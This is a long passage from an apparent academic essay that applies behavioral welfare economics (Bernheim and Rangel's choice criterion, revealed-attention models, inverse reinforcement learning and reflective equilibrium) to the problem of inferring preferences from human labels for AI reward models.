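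Bernheim and Rangel suggest identifying ancillary conditions by imagining that the person hands the decision to someone else. A planner who has to give someone a red or a green car can sensibly ask which one that person would choose, because the car's color is the same whoever chooses. A feature of the act of choosing, such as when the person decides, does not carry over to the planner's decision, so they treat it as ancillary. By this test, Bernheim explains, hunger while ordering a meal is an ancillary condition, but hunger while eating it is not.

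After training, an AI system picks an answer for the user with no labeler present. The question is therefore which features of the labeler's choice remain when the user receives the answer.

| Feature | What is left when the system chooses for the user | Ancillary? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer order | Nothing, since the user sees one answer | Yes |
| Length | The user still has to read the long answer | No |
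| Formatting | Headings and bold text, if the user's screen displays them | Usually not |
| Time limit | Nothing, since the deadline was the labeler's | Yes |
| Fatigue | The user's own tiredness, but not the labeler's | Only the labeler's |

Labelers are known to be biased toward long answers, which is a problem for P*. A labeler who always picks the longer answer is consistent, so P* ranks that answer higher. If the labeler does this because long answers look thorough, the cause is a false belief about what the answer contains rather than an ancillary condition. Formatting works the same way, except where the labeling tool and the user's app display the same text differently.

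Bernheim requires ancillary conditions to come from outside the person's own behavior. If that behavior determines a condition, the analyst has described the problem wrongly. A two-minute limit set by a data vendor is therefore an ancillary condition, but the share of that time a labeler spends checking a citation is not, because it is part of what the labeler does. Attention can't be an ancillary condition for the same reason. Developers can only vary the things that affect it, such as deadlines and pay, and see whether the choices change.

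These classifications are open to dispute, and Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to choose different ones. They claim only that the method works with any classification and makes clear what people disagree about.

### When labelers see only pairs

The proof that P* has no cycles depends on a choice from the full set of options in the supposed cycle. Labelers who compare two answers at a time never make that choice.

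Bernheim and Rangel's own example shows how a missing choice can make P* cyclic. A person chooses a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c}, and a from {a, b, c}. The person never chooses b when a is available, or c when b is available, so a P* b and b P* c. Options a and c are unranked, because the person picked c from the pair and a from the trio. That leaves a as the only option with nothing ranked above it. Without the choice from the trio, the person has never chosen a when c was available, so c P* a. P* is then a cycle, and every option has another ranked above it.

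Developers could fix this by asking labelers to choose from larger sets. Covering every set would be expensive, since n outputs form 2ⁿ − n − 1 sets of two or more (11 sets for four outputs and 1,013 for ten). But developers could look for cycles in the pairwise data and ask labelers to choose only from the sets of outputs that form them. Whichever output a labeler picks from such a set, the pick removes the ranking that placed another output above it.

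Larger sets also demand more attention. Bernheim and Rangel consider trusting only choices between two options, on the grounds that people process these more accurately, but they concede that this gives up the guarantee against cycles. Bernheim would accept the restriction for someone with well-behaved preferences who settles for "good enough" when facing more than two options, since that person's choices between pairs would not form a cycle anyway. A developer can't assume that a pool of labelers fits this description, and so has reason to use pairs for accuracy and larger sets to guard against cycles.

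### When almost nothing is "never chosen"

Bernheim and Rangel treat what a person is willing to choose in each situation as a settled fact, but labels are noisy. Suppose everyone agrees that A is better than B, but 2% of labels are misclicks for B. There is an 82% chance that ten labels all favor A, but only a 13% chance that a hundred do. The more labels a developer collects, the fewer pairs P* ranks. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, every output has some chance of winning every comparison, so with unlimited labels P* would rank nothing.

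The obvious fix is to replace "never" with "rarely", so that x ranks above y if people choose y at most a share ε of the time whenever x is available. This still rules out short cycles. In a cycle of N options, each option has another ranked above it, so people would choose each one at most a share ε of the time from the full set. Those shares must add up to 1, so Nε must be at least 1. With ε = 5%, a cycle would need at least 20 options. This argument again relies on choices from larger sets. With pairs alone, the three-option cycle can occur however small ε is.

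A threshold also allows the analyst to overrule some choices, and never doing so was a large part of the approach's appeal. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar rule, under which the analyst follows what a person ordinarily chooses and ignores rare exceptions. They object that frequency can be counted in many ways, since an analyst can multiply slight variations of a situation at will. They also point out that people may choose best under a rare condition.

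Both objections apply to labeling. If 1% of comparisons come from specialists with an hour to spend, and all of them prefer B, a 5% threshold on the pooled labels ignores them. Applying the threshold separately within each condition prevents this but takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of labelers would choose B in a given condition, a developer needs 59 labels with none for B. Even with enough data, if only one labeler in fifty notices the dangerous dose in a medical answer, the threshold ignores that vote because it can't be distinguished from a slip.

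P* describes one person's choices, so pooling different people creates another problem. Bernheim and Rangel extend it to groups by requiring every member to choose the same option unambiguously. A large pool of labelers with varied tastes would rarely meet that standard.

### How much P* decides in practice

Critics have argued that P* could leave most options unranked. Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, tested this on two sets of real choices. In a laboratory experiment, 102 students chose among plans for receiving €48 in installments. Each student chose from every possible set drawn from four plans, then did the same with four more. The second dataset covers ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone.

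| | Payment plans | Groceries |
|---|---|---|
| People whose choices form cycles | 53% | 100% |
| People for whom P* itself has a cycle | 0% | 19% |
| Share of possible comparisons that P* decides | 80% | 99.2% |
| Average number of options per set that P* leaves in contention | 1.32 | 1.31 |

The last two rows cover only people whose choices form cycles. Bouacida and Martin counted every choice as welfare-relevant, and leaving some out could only make P* more decisive. The figures are impressive because critics expected P* to be indecisive.

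These figures probably overstate how many pairs P* would rank for labelers. P* leaves a pair unranked when two choices conflict, and these datasets contain few choices that could conflict over any given pair. Any two payment plans from the same group of four appear together in only four sets. The grocery figures rest on 120 bundles per household, so usually only two purchases bear on any pair of bundles, one of each bundle. If a hundred people label the same pair of AI outputs, a single disagreement is enough to leave that pair unranked.

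The 19% figure also shows that cycles occur in real data. P* had no cycles for any of the students, who had chosen from every possible set, but it had cycles for some households, whose choices covered only some of the possible sets. Missing data can even make P* contradict itself, because a literal reading ranks x and y each above the other if a person never chooses either when both are available. Bouacida and Martin avoid this by ranking x above y only if the person has also chosen x at least once when y was available.

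They tested a second criterion, the transitive core, which the economist Hiroki Nishimura proposed. It keeps the ranking of x over y only if everything chosen over x is also chosen over y, and x is chosen over everything that y is chosen over. Choices from all the pairs are enough to guarantee that the resulting ranking has no cycles, which makes the criterion attractive for pairwise labels. In the grocery data, it produced no cycles and still decided 98.5% of the comparisons. When three options form a cycle, it leaves them unranked relative to one another.

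Sometimes an undecided comparison also matters less than it seems. Bernheim describes a study of American workplace pensions in which employees behaved as if departing from the default contribution were extremely burdensome. Most explanations of this behavior imply that the burden would look tiny in other conditions. The best default turned out to be much the same whichever condition was trusted, because the burden only counts for employees who depart from the default, and those employees behaved as if it were small.

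### Agreement on the wrong answer

A more basic weakness is that choices can agree because the same mistake affects all of them. In the earlier example of the dangerous dose that labelers rarely check, suppose the dangerous answer is also much longer and better presented, so that the default term is −4. About 98% of labelers then choose it, whichever order the answers appear in. With a 5% threshold, the dangerous answer ranks above the safe one. Economists who model attention directly make the same criticism of P*, using a supermarket example.

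The reliability of P* therefore depends on the range of conditions under which labelers choose. Developers who want it to reflect hidden flaws have to include conditions that help labelers notice them, for instance by giving labelers more time or pointing out the dosage table. Some labelers would then choose the safe answer, so P* would no longer rank the dangerous one above it. To rank the safe answer higher, developers would also have to discard the choices of labelers who missed the dose.

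Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. They imagine someone who chooses x after hearing two options described aloud, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the first choice is clearly the better guide to what the person prefers. This evidence comes from outside the choices, and the analyst can use it without having an opinion about x and y. Bernheim and Rangel want a reason for each deletion because discarding choices never makes P* less decisive.

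Bernheim and Rangel argue that if a developer shows labelers their hurried and careful choices and asks which one they stand by, the answer is just one more choice. Giving it priority over the other two takes a separate argument, and asking people which choice should have priority leads to an endless series of further choices.

### Does inattention count as a mistake?

Economists often define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences. Bernheim points out that this becomes circular, because economists also infer true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. His 2016 article instead defines a choice as a mistake when two conditions hold. First, the person's understanding of the options conflicts with the information available to them, which he calls characterization failure. Second, the person would choose another available option over the mistaken one in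 a setting without that failure.

In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she remembers it containing bananas. It contains pears, and the red box contains apples. Her memory has failed, but her choice is a mistake only if she prefers apples to pears. An analyst can find out by letting her look inside both boxes and choose again.

The definition reflects a change in why Bernheim thinks choices deserve deference. In the 2008 lecture, he defended defining welfare directly in terms of choice. In the later article, he defers to choices because they express people's judgments, and only when those judgments are correctly informed. He still uses P* to handle conflicts among the remaining choices, since even well-informed judgments may vary with context. Economists willing to assume a single stable preference can go further, as Goldin and Reck do.

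Inattention can meet this definition of a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel's standard example is the American visitor to London who looks left and steps in front of a bus, despite knowing that traffic comes from the right. The labeler who misses a dangerous dose is in much the same position. A developer could ask the labeler what dose the answer recommended. If the labeler gets it wrong, then switches to the other answer after seeing the correct figure, the original choice meets both parts of the definition.

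A change in choices doesn't by itself show that people had overlooked something. Bernheim discusses a study by Chetty, Looney and Kroft, who found that shoppers buy less when price tags include sales tax than when the store adds it at the register. The researchers also surveyed shoppers leaving the store and found that most knew about the tax, so overlooking it may not explain the difference. Bernheim argues that the new tags might have changed what shoppers cared about, perhaps by making them think about handing money to the government. Similarly, if a labeling tool highlights citations in red and labelers then choose differently, they may be noticing errors they used to miss, or they may be giving citations too much weight. Asking them factual questions about the answers would help show which.

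Telling labelers to be more careful doesn't solve the problem either. In an experiment by Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, a lesson on compound interest improved people's knowledge and shifted their investment choices in the expected direction, but it did not make them better off overall. They had responded to the lesson's motivational parts and changed their choices indiscriminately. Labelers who have just heard a lecture on fabricated citations might likewise mark down every answer that contains one.

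Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake only if the chooser misread available information, so his definition leaves out some errors that matter for deliberative reward. If a labeler can't open the legal database and accepts an invented case, the choice is not a mistake in his sense, but the invented case would still lower the answer's deliberative reward. A labeler who could check the database but would lose twenty minutes' pay by doing so is harder to classify. Skipping the check may be rational, and the definition does not specify how costly information can be and still count as available.

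The definition protects labelers from developers who would dismiss choices they dislike. Bernheim imagines an economist who insists that a man who never orders salad really prefers it and skips it out of habit. If there is no setting in which the man would order salad, Bernheim sees no reason to believe the economist. By the same standard, a developer who blames labelers' preference for long answers on inattention should be able to show that they misunderstood those answers and that they choose the shorter ones once they understand both. If labelers know exactly what each answer contains and still prefer the longer one, their choice should still count.

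When flaws are very well hidden, people may not understand the options in any ordinary labeling situation, in which case pruning would remove every choice. Bernheim and Rangel face the same problem with people who have dementia. They suggest using the choices of similar people who can process the information, and they openly call this paternalism. For AI outputs, the natural substitutes are specialists who can find the flaw, although a specialist may differ from the original labeler in taste as well as knowledge.

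## The case for modeling attention and recovering the preference behind the choice

A developer who discards a choice because the labeler overlooked something also loses any evidence it could give about the labeler's preferences. For example, a labeler who read only two of five answers still picked the one they preferred of those two. Some economists and AI researchers therefore keep such choices, model what people pay attention to, and use that model to infer their preferences.

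Choice data do not directly show either attention or preference. If people can overlook any option, every set of choices fits every preference, because people could have noticed only what they picked. To recover preferences, the approach needs a believable assumption about attention that still rules out some explanations of the choices.

### What a changed choice reveals

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, propose such an assumption. Write c(S) for the option a person picks from a set S, and Γ(S) for the consideration set, the part of S they attend to. The person has one stable ranking and picks the best option in Γ(S). The assumption is that

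if x is not in Γ(S), then Γ(S without x) = Γ(S)

In words, removing an option that the person had overlooked does not change what they consider. A Γ with this property is an attention filter. Someone who looks only at the three cheapest suppliers has one, and so does someone who reads only the first page of search results. So does a person who decides rationally what to inspect, because removing an option they were ignoring doesn't make it worth the effort to inspect another that wasn't worth it before.

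This is enough to infer some preferences. The rule is:

x is better than y if the person picks x from some set T, and removing y from T changes the choice

The person always picks the best option they consider, so if removing y from T changes their choice from x to something else, the consideration set must have changed. Removing an option changes the consideration set only if the person was considering that option, so they considered y in T and still picked x. Since the ranking is transitive, if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that nothing more follows from the choices, so if these inferences leave a pair unranked, either order fits the data.

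The rule is more cautious than P*, which ranks x above y if people never choose y when x is available. For the person who picked a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c}, and a from {a, b, c}, P* ranks a above b and b above c. The attention rule ranks only a above b, because removing b from {a, b, c} changes the choice from a to c. The person may like a best, then b, then c, and have missed a when choosing between a and c. Or they may like c best, then a, then b, and have missed c whenever b was there. In that case, P* is wrong to rank b above c.

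### The supermarket with two aisles

P* can be wrong even when the choices cover every possible set. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a supermarket that sells up to four products, x, y, z and t, in two aisles. Each aisle holds at most two products, and x and y are too big to share an aisle. Staff fill the first aisle before the second. They put y and z in the first aisle whenever they have them, and add t there only if there is room after placing everything else. One customer likes t best, then x, then z, then y, but only visits the first aisle.

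| On sale | In the first aisle | Customer takes |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z, t | y, z | z |
| x, z, t | x, z | x |
| x, t | x, t | t |
| x, y | y | y |

The customer never takes x when y is on sale, because y keeps x out of the first aisle. If the store has only x and y, the customer takes y. P* therefore ranks y above x, even though the customer prefers x.

The attention rule ranks this pair correctly. When y sells out, the choice changes from z to x, so z is better than y. When z sells out too, the choice changes from x to t, so x is better than z, and therefore better than y. An analyst can work this out without knowing the store's layout, as long as the customer's attention works as a filter. But the rule can't show that t is the customer's favorite, because removing another product never changes a choice of t.

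Bernheim and Rangel have a good reply. Their rule for discarding misunderstood choices covers cases in which a person attends to only a small part of what is available. They add that an analyst who understood the person's thinking well enough could reinterpret the choice as one from the options the person believed they had. A customer who takes y, thinking nothing else is on sale, has chosen y from {y}, which is no evidence that they prefer y to x. If we reinterpret every choice in the example this way, the customer chooses z over y and x over z, which is the same ranking the attention rule gives.

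Researchers still disagree about how to find out what the person saw. Bernheim and Rangel want evidence from outside the choices, and they suspect that in most cases recovering the perceived set is beyond current economics, neuroscience and psychology. Masatlioglu and colleagues infer it from the choices, which avoids collecting outside evidence but relies on the filter assumption. That assumption can fail in ordinary labeling tools. Suppose a tool lists eight answers but only two fit on the screen, and a labeler skips the first because it is long. If the developer removes that answer, the third moves into view, so removing an ignored answer changes what the labeler considers.

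### Why pairs of outputs reveal nothing

Most data for reward models consist of pairwise comparisons, from which the rule can't identify any preferences. If a labeler picks A from {A, B} and we take B away, only A is left, so the choice can't change. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because a labeler who noticed only the winning output in each pair could have produced any pattern of choices, with or without cycles, whatever their true ranking.

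To use the rule, a developer needs choices from sets of three or more outputs, and separate choices from the same sets with one output removed. A single ranking of five outputs implies a pick from every smaller set, but those picks never conflict, so it can't reveal a changed choice. The developer would have to collect separate rankings of overlapping sets, such as A, B and C in one session and A and C in another. If the labeler ranks A first in the trio and C first in the pair, then A is better than B. The developer would learn nothing from a perfectly consistent labeler, who might be attentive or might be noticing only one output each time.

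Larger sets can also lead to surprising conclusions. Masatlioglu and colleagues discuss someone who picks x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and x from {x, z}, but picks z from all three. Removing either x or y from the trio changes the choice, so the rule ranks z first, although z loses both of its pairs. They explain this by supposing that z is hard to find and that the person searches for it only when x and y are hard to choose between. This could well be true of a shopper, but a labeler doesn't have to search for an output that is already on the screen, and may have found three outputs too many to read properly. If so, the pairs are the better guide, because the rule's conclusion rests on the least careful of the four choices.

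A deeper problem for reward models is that labelers mostly miss features of outputs, not whole outputs. Suppose labelers are choosing among three answers to a medical question. Answer A gives a dangerous dose, B gives a safe one, and C gives the same safe dose in its first line and ends with an important warning about drug interactions. When labelers see only A and B, they don't check the dose and choose A because it is better written. When C is included, its first line makes them notice that A's dose is different, so they reject A and pick B without reading as far as C's warning. Removing C changes the choice from B to A, so the rule ranks B above C. Yet every labeler would rank C first after reading all three answers in full. The model can't represent this mistake, because the labelers considered every option but missed some of the contents.

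### How much an attention floor recovers

Freer and Nosratabadi (2023), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, tested how much the rule recovers from real choices. In their experiment, 113 students at Waseda University in Japan chose among ten plans for receiving 2,400 yen in installments. Each student chose from 20 menus of two to eight plans. The attention-filter model fitted every student's choices, but for 63% of them it revealed no preference between any two plans. It would also have fitted 96% of simulated students who chose at random, so the good fit is weak evidence that the model is true.

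A further assumption is an attention floor, a minimum number of options that the person considers. With a floor of two, the person always compares the option they pick with at least one other. Some choices then show only that the chosen option is better than at least one of the others, but this can still be enough to rank two options. Suppose someone picks y from {y, w} and x from {x, y, w}. The first choice shows that y is better than w, and the second shows that x is better than y or better than w. If x is better than y, it is also better than w by transitivity, so x is better than w in either case.

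| Options a student must consider | Students whose choices fit | Random choosers who fit | Share of the 45 comparisons recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 100% | 96% | 1% |
| At least 2 | 99% | 46% | 20% |
| At least 3 | 88% | 24% | 35% |
| At least 4 | 69% | 1% | 44% |
| All | 34% | 0% | 63% |

The last column is an average over the students whose choices fit the floor. Raising the floor from one to two seems worthwhile, since it excludes almost no students and recovers about nine comparisons per student, a third of what full attention would give. Higher floors recover more, but they contradict the choices many students made.

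With pairs of AI outputs, though, a floor of two means that labelers consider both, so the developer is back to taking every choice as a true preference. Freer and Nosratabadi report that their gains survive without the two-plan menus, so a floor does add information when people choose from larger sets. But it only sets how many options people consider at least. Labelers who miss the wrong dose have still looked at both answers, so their choice would count as a true preference.

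### Varying a price instead of the menu

Another way to learn from choices between two options is to keep the options the same and change one of their attributes. Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, does this with price. In a simplified version of the model, people decide whether to buy a product or keep their money. Everyone values the product equally, at v dollars, but each person considers it only if its price is below a personal threshold. If G(p) is the share of people whose threshold is p or lower, then

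share who buy at price p = 1 − G(p) if p is below v, and 0 otherwise

Sales fall as the price rises because fewer people consider the product, so we can't infer v from the decline alone. But if some people consider the product at every price, they keep buying until the price reaches v and then all stop at once, so v is the lowest price at which nobody buys. Unlike the attention-filter rule, this method recovers a value from binary choices alone, and works even when the same attribute affects both attention and value.

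If nobody pays full attention, the method gives only a lower bound on v, but even that bound can differ greatly from the usual estimate. Suppose the share of people who buy is 1 − p/3 for prices up to $3, and the price rises from $1 to $2. One-third of people buy at neither price, one-third keep buying and lose $1 each, and one-third stop buying. On the standard account, everyone pays attention and tastes differ, so those who stop must value the product at between $1 and $2, and each loses less than $1. On Patel's account, they value it at $3 or more and stop only because they no longer consider it, so each loses at least $2. The average loss across all people is 50 cents on the standard account and at least $1 on Patel's.

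The sales figures can't show which account is right. Patel proves that whenever choices fit a common version of the standard account, in which income has no effect on what people buy, they also fit the attention model. So an analyst can use the method to identify people's welfare only if the analyst already believes that people share a preference and differ in attention. Patel also concedes that judging one person's welfare partly by other people's choices is philosophically less appealing than an experiment that observes each person choosing under better conditions.

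A developer could try something similar with length in place of price. The developer would take an answer with better content than its rival, pad it with harmless filler, and find the length at which no labeler picks it any more. If all labelers share a preference and some of them will read an answer however long it is, that length shows how much filler they would put up with to get the better content. A shared preference is plausible when labelers follow the same detailed instructions on a factual question. The method also requires that padding never wins an answer extra votes, but labelers tend to favor long answers.

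### Inferring mistakes and preferences together

AI researchers met the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, inferring what someone values from their behavior. They usually assume that people choose well apart from random mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that many mistakes are systematic, so treating them as random noise leads to wrong conclusions. For example, someone who smokes every day but wishes they could quit would appear to value smoking.

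They start from a standard formula in which a person takes action a with probability proportional to e^(α·EU(a)). EU(a) is the action's expected utility, and α controls how reliably the person picks the best action. With only two actions this is the Bradley–Terry model, with α·EU as the score. Evans and his co-authors then change what goes into EU. They compute it from the person's own beliefs, which may be false. They also let the person discount a reward d steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + kd), which makes nearby temptations unusually strong. Finally, they infer everything at once with Bayes' rule:

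P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ)

Here θ contains the person's utilities, beliefs, discount rate k and reliability α, and whether they foresee giving in to temptation.

In one test, a person goes out to eat three times, choosing a donut store twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that leaves out temptation infers that the person prefers donuts. The joint model gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café. On the café trip they took a longer route that avoided a donut store, which makes sense for someone who wants the café and knows they would give in on the way. Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people and take the result as support for the model, because 54% also inferred a preference for the café. But the margin of error is seven points, so it isn't clear that most people would agree.

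False beliefs matter more than temptation for labelers, who usually assume an unchecked citation is real. The method can represent false beliefs. When a noodle shop near the person's route is closed, the model includes the possibility that they set out for noodles without knowing it was closed. It then raises its estimate of how much they like noodles, even though they never ate any. A model could similarly infer that a labeler values accurate citations even though they chose an answer with an invented one.

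A route contains many small decisions, so the model could infer a great deal from the detour, but a click on one of two answers carries very little information. A difference that people often miss and a difference that is small can produce the same 55% split, so under Bayes' rule the relative odds of the two explanations stay where the prior put them, however many labels arrive. Armstrong and Mindermann have proved more generally that behavior alone can't separate a person's values from their mistakes. Evans and colleagues accept that a few actions often fit several explanations, and they count it as a strength that their method reports this uncertainty. The reported uncertainty is useful to a developer only if the prior was reasonable.

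Labelers also change as they work, and may judge citations much better in their tenth week than in their first. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the rewards of someone who is still learning to pursue them. They consider people whose average shortfall from the best fixed strategy approaches zero over time, and people whose behavior gradually approaches the standard formula above. They prove that some inference methods work in these settings and that no such guarantee is possible for others.

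### When the model of the labeler is wrong

Steinhardt and Evans warn that a wrong model of the human can produce wrong values with great confidence. In their example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. One model assumes that she plans optimally apart from random noise. An optimal planner would do the task on the first day or never, so after six days of waiting this model is very confident that she doesn't care about it. A model that allows for procrastination never becomes confident of that. A model can also infer the wrong values if it is wrong about what people know. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a model that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they enjoy the walk.

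A half-right model of labelers can be worse than none. In the earlier example of the dangerous dose in the longer answer, Δ* is 4 in favor of the safe answer, β is 0.05, η is −0.5, and the observed log odds are −0.3. Suppose a developer correctly estimates β but doesn't know about the length bias, and so assumes that η is zero. The corrected estimate of the gap is

−0.3 / 0.05 = −6

An ordinary Bradley–Terry model would score the dangerous answer only 0.3 higher. The corrected model scores it 6 higher and predicts that fully attentive labelers would choose it more than 99% of the time. Dividing by β recovers the hidden difference, but it also multiplies any error in η by twenty.

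When β is 0.5, the same correction works fairly well. The log odds are −0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 1.5, and dividing by 0.5 gives an estimate of 3, which is closer to the true gap of 4 than the uncorrected 1.5. So training that adjusts for bias is more trustworthy for flaws that labelers often notice than for the well-hidden flaws that motivated it.

Checking how well a model predicts people's choices may not expose the problem. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behavior correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong could easily do worse. A developer who selects models by accuracy would then choose the one with the wrong values. The error would show up only in a new situation, for example if a shortcut to the goal appeared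 and the first model predicted that the person would ignore it.

These are strong objections to trusting any single model of attention, but a developer can't escape them by declining to model labelers. The Bradley–Terry model already assumes that labelers see everything relevant and make only random errors. *Revealed Attention* makes the same point about classical revealed preference, which assumes that people consider every available option. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* lists the models that researchers most often use to connect behavior to values, and observes that the true relationship is far more complex than any of them. If a developer knows that labelers favor length but leaves this out of the model, the model assumes that length has no effect on their choices.

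It therefore makes sense to try several plausible models and trust a ranking more when it holds under all of them. Masatlioglu and colleagues similarly define x as revealed preferred to y only if x ranks above y in every combination of ranking and attention filter that fits the choices. When a decision is needed anyway, they suggest keeping the rankings that the attention model supports and using another method only for pairs that the model leaves open.

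A model that predicts choices in every situation could still be wrong about values. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. Whether we assume that he values smoking or that he is addicted and doesn't value it, we can predict what he does across a wide range of circumstances. Steinhardt and Evans think people decide between the two explanations using what they know about addiction and other people's values, which is hard to write down as an assumption in a model.

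## The case for targeting what people would judge after careful thought

Watching Bob can't show whether he values smoking, so we could instead ask what he would decide if he took in the evidence about its risks and thought it over. Some economists and computer scientists believe algorithms should target what a person would decide under these conditions, even if the person never thinks it over and no recorded choice reflects that decision.

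Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, illustrate the idea with an imaginary "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner can't resist Doritos, so keeps only a few small bags in the house. The pantry records that the owner finishes every bag, so it orders bigger bags and then more of them, and the owner eats far more Doritos than they want to. The pantry accurately predicted what the owner would eat, but its makers had promised that it would learn the owner's preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem, in which the goal depends on a mental state that the data don't measure and developers have to work backward to that state from behavior. More data of the same kind would only improve the predictions of what the owner eats.

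Their other main example is a system that reads x-rays. Developers train it to predict what radiologists say, but they want the radiologists' expert judgment. Radiologists may make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, and the system learns from the diagnoses they make when tired as well as when fresh. A hired labeler is much like the radiologist, since the developer is paying for a judgment about someone else's case. A user who clicks on one of two replies to their own question is more like the owner of the pantry.

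There is some evidence that people's choices differ from what they would judge after careful thought. In an audit of Facebook that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, the news feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after the auditors accounted for how much the content interested the user. When asked directly, users valued the two groups of posts about equally. People may hide a bias in a survey, but Facebook's algorithm for suggesting new friends, which learns from more deliberate choices, did not show the same pattern. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure also seemed to increase the bias. Together these results make it fairly likely that the news feed had learned from habits its users wouldn't endorse.

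### The error between a choice and a considered choice

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, turn this idea into a general target. They write D(X) for the choice a person actually makes, where X covers the person's preferences and circumstances. D*(X) is the choice the same person would make with all the information they could feasibly get at the time, a full understanding of the context, and careful thought. The difference is the error:

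ε(X) = D(X) − D*(X)

Ludwig and colleagues call D* the person's reflective equilibrium, a term from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls used it for the state people reach when they have adjusted their moral principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two agree. Ludwig and colleagues apply it to everyday decisions and use it only for the resulting choice, not the process of reflection, so a person who arrives at the considered choice in two seconds, or with a computer's help, has met the standard.

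They then compare existing approaches by what each one assumes about the error.

| Approach | Assumption about ε(X) |
|---|---|
| Revealed preference | Close to zero for everyone |
| Nudges | In the same direction for everyone, or at least on average |
| Recommender systems | Averages zero once the system accounts for the person and the context |
| Reflective equilibrium | Can be large, and varies with the person and the context |

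Suppose two workers each save 3% of their pay. After careful thought, one would save 8%, and the other, who is behind on the rent, would save 1%. The first is therefore saving 5 percentage points too little, and the second 2 points too much. If their employer nudges both to 6%, the first will be only 2 points too low, but the second will be 5 points too high. A developer who subtracts a fixed length penalty from every reward score takes the same risk, because the penalty improves scores where labelers mistook length for quality but worsens them where labelers wanted the extra detail.

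Errors of this sort can have serious consequences. In New York City, 47% of people who received a court summons for a low-level offense failed to appear, and the courts assumed that they had chosen not to. When researchers redesigned the form to make the time and place easy to find, failures to appear fell by seven percentage points. So some of the people who missed court would have come if they had understood the form. The experiment doesn't show whether the others, about 40% of recipients, had understood it and decided to stay away.

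### Testing whether a judgment has settled

D* is a choice people may never make, so Ludwig and colleagues need a way to recognize it. They suggest giving a small random sample of people more information, other suggestions and new ways of framing the decision. People who have already reached their considered judgment should seldom change their minds. Ludwig and colleagues call this test imperfect and would rely on it only in some circumstances.

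The rarely checked dose and the two similar summaries both produced a 55% split, but the test can tell the two cases apart. If the developer points out the dosage table and labelers check it, the share choosing the safe answer rises to 98%. Labelers comparing the summaries could already see everything that mattered, so their split stays at 55% whatever the developer adds.

The developer has to look at these shares rather than at whether individual labelers change their minds. If each labeler has a 55% chance of choosing the better summary each time they see the pair, about half (2 × 0.55 × 0.45) will switch between two sittings without having learned anything.

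A judgment can be wrong even if it doesn't change when labelers see more information. If the developer adds a page on the history of the drug instead of pointing out the dosage table, nobody changes their mind, and the dangerous answer appears to have survived scrutiny. A labeler who always picks the longer answer will pass almost any version of the test, while a labeler whose first judgment was sound can fail it if the new material is persuasive but misleading. The test is therefore most useful to a developer who already suspects where the flaw is and can supply accurate information about it.

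Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, in *Human bias in algorithm design*, recommend asking people what they prefer on reflection but not relying on their answers alone, because people often can't explain their preferences. They also point out that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. The watch list may be closer to a considered judgment, but because people can add a film without watching it, the list may also show what they would like to think they enjoy.

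### Where considered choice and deliberative reward come apart

Like D*, deliberative reward, R*, is a judgment that people may never have made. But Xing defines R* by the principal's intended criterion, whereas D* depends on the chooser's own preferences. An example from Kleinberg and colleagues shows why a developer might want the principal's criterion. Baseball's rulebook defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires' calls form a shorter, wider oval, and a system trained on those calls would learn the oval. The right target is the rectangle, even if umpires would prefer a different zone on reflection. The written instructions given to labelers serve the same purpose as the rulebook.

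However, the labeling instructions may not serve users' interests. Suppose a travel company tells labelers to prefer answers that recommend its own hotels. A fully attentive labeler who follows the instructions would pick the answer that names the company's hotel, so that answer has the higher R*, even if a traveler who thought carefully would choose a better and cheaper hotel next door. More attentive labeling would only make the reward model favor the company's hotels more reliably. A developer who says that R* reflects users' interests therefore also has to show that the instructions serve those interests.

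The two targets can also differ in what information they count. D* covers only what a person could feasibly have known at the time. In Xing's model, the relevant evidence includes the hidden consequences of each output. Suppose an answer recommends a medicine that the manufacturer recalls a month later for a defect nobody knew about. Choosing that answer was not an error by the standard of D*, but R* might still be lower for it, depending on how broadly the developer reads "all relevant information". The narrower reading seems better in this case, because marking an answer down for bad luck teaches the system little. But the developer can check an invented case in the legal database even when the labeler can't, so what counts as feasible should depend on what the developer could find out, not only on what the labeler could.

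R* is also a number, whereas D* is only a choice. If everyone would choose the safe dose on reflection, and would also choose the slightly better summary, D* treats the two cases alike. But in training, a larger difference in score pushes the chatbot more strongly toward one kind of answer, so a developer who adopts D* as the target still needs some measure of how much better the considered choice is.

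### Does careful thought lead to one answer?

Philosophers have debated a similar proposal for decades. On a full-information account, what is good for a person is what they would want if they knew all about their options, including what it would be like to live with each one. Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton developed or endorsed versions of this view. Its appeal is clear when someone wants to drink a glass of bleach because they think it is water, since they would not want to drink it if they knew what it was.

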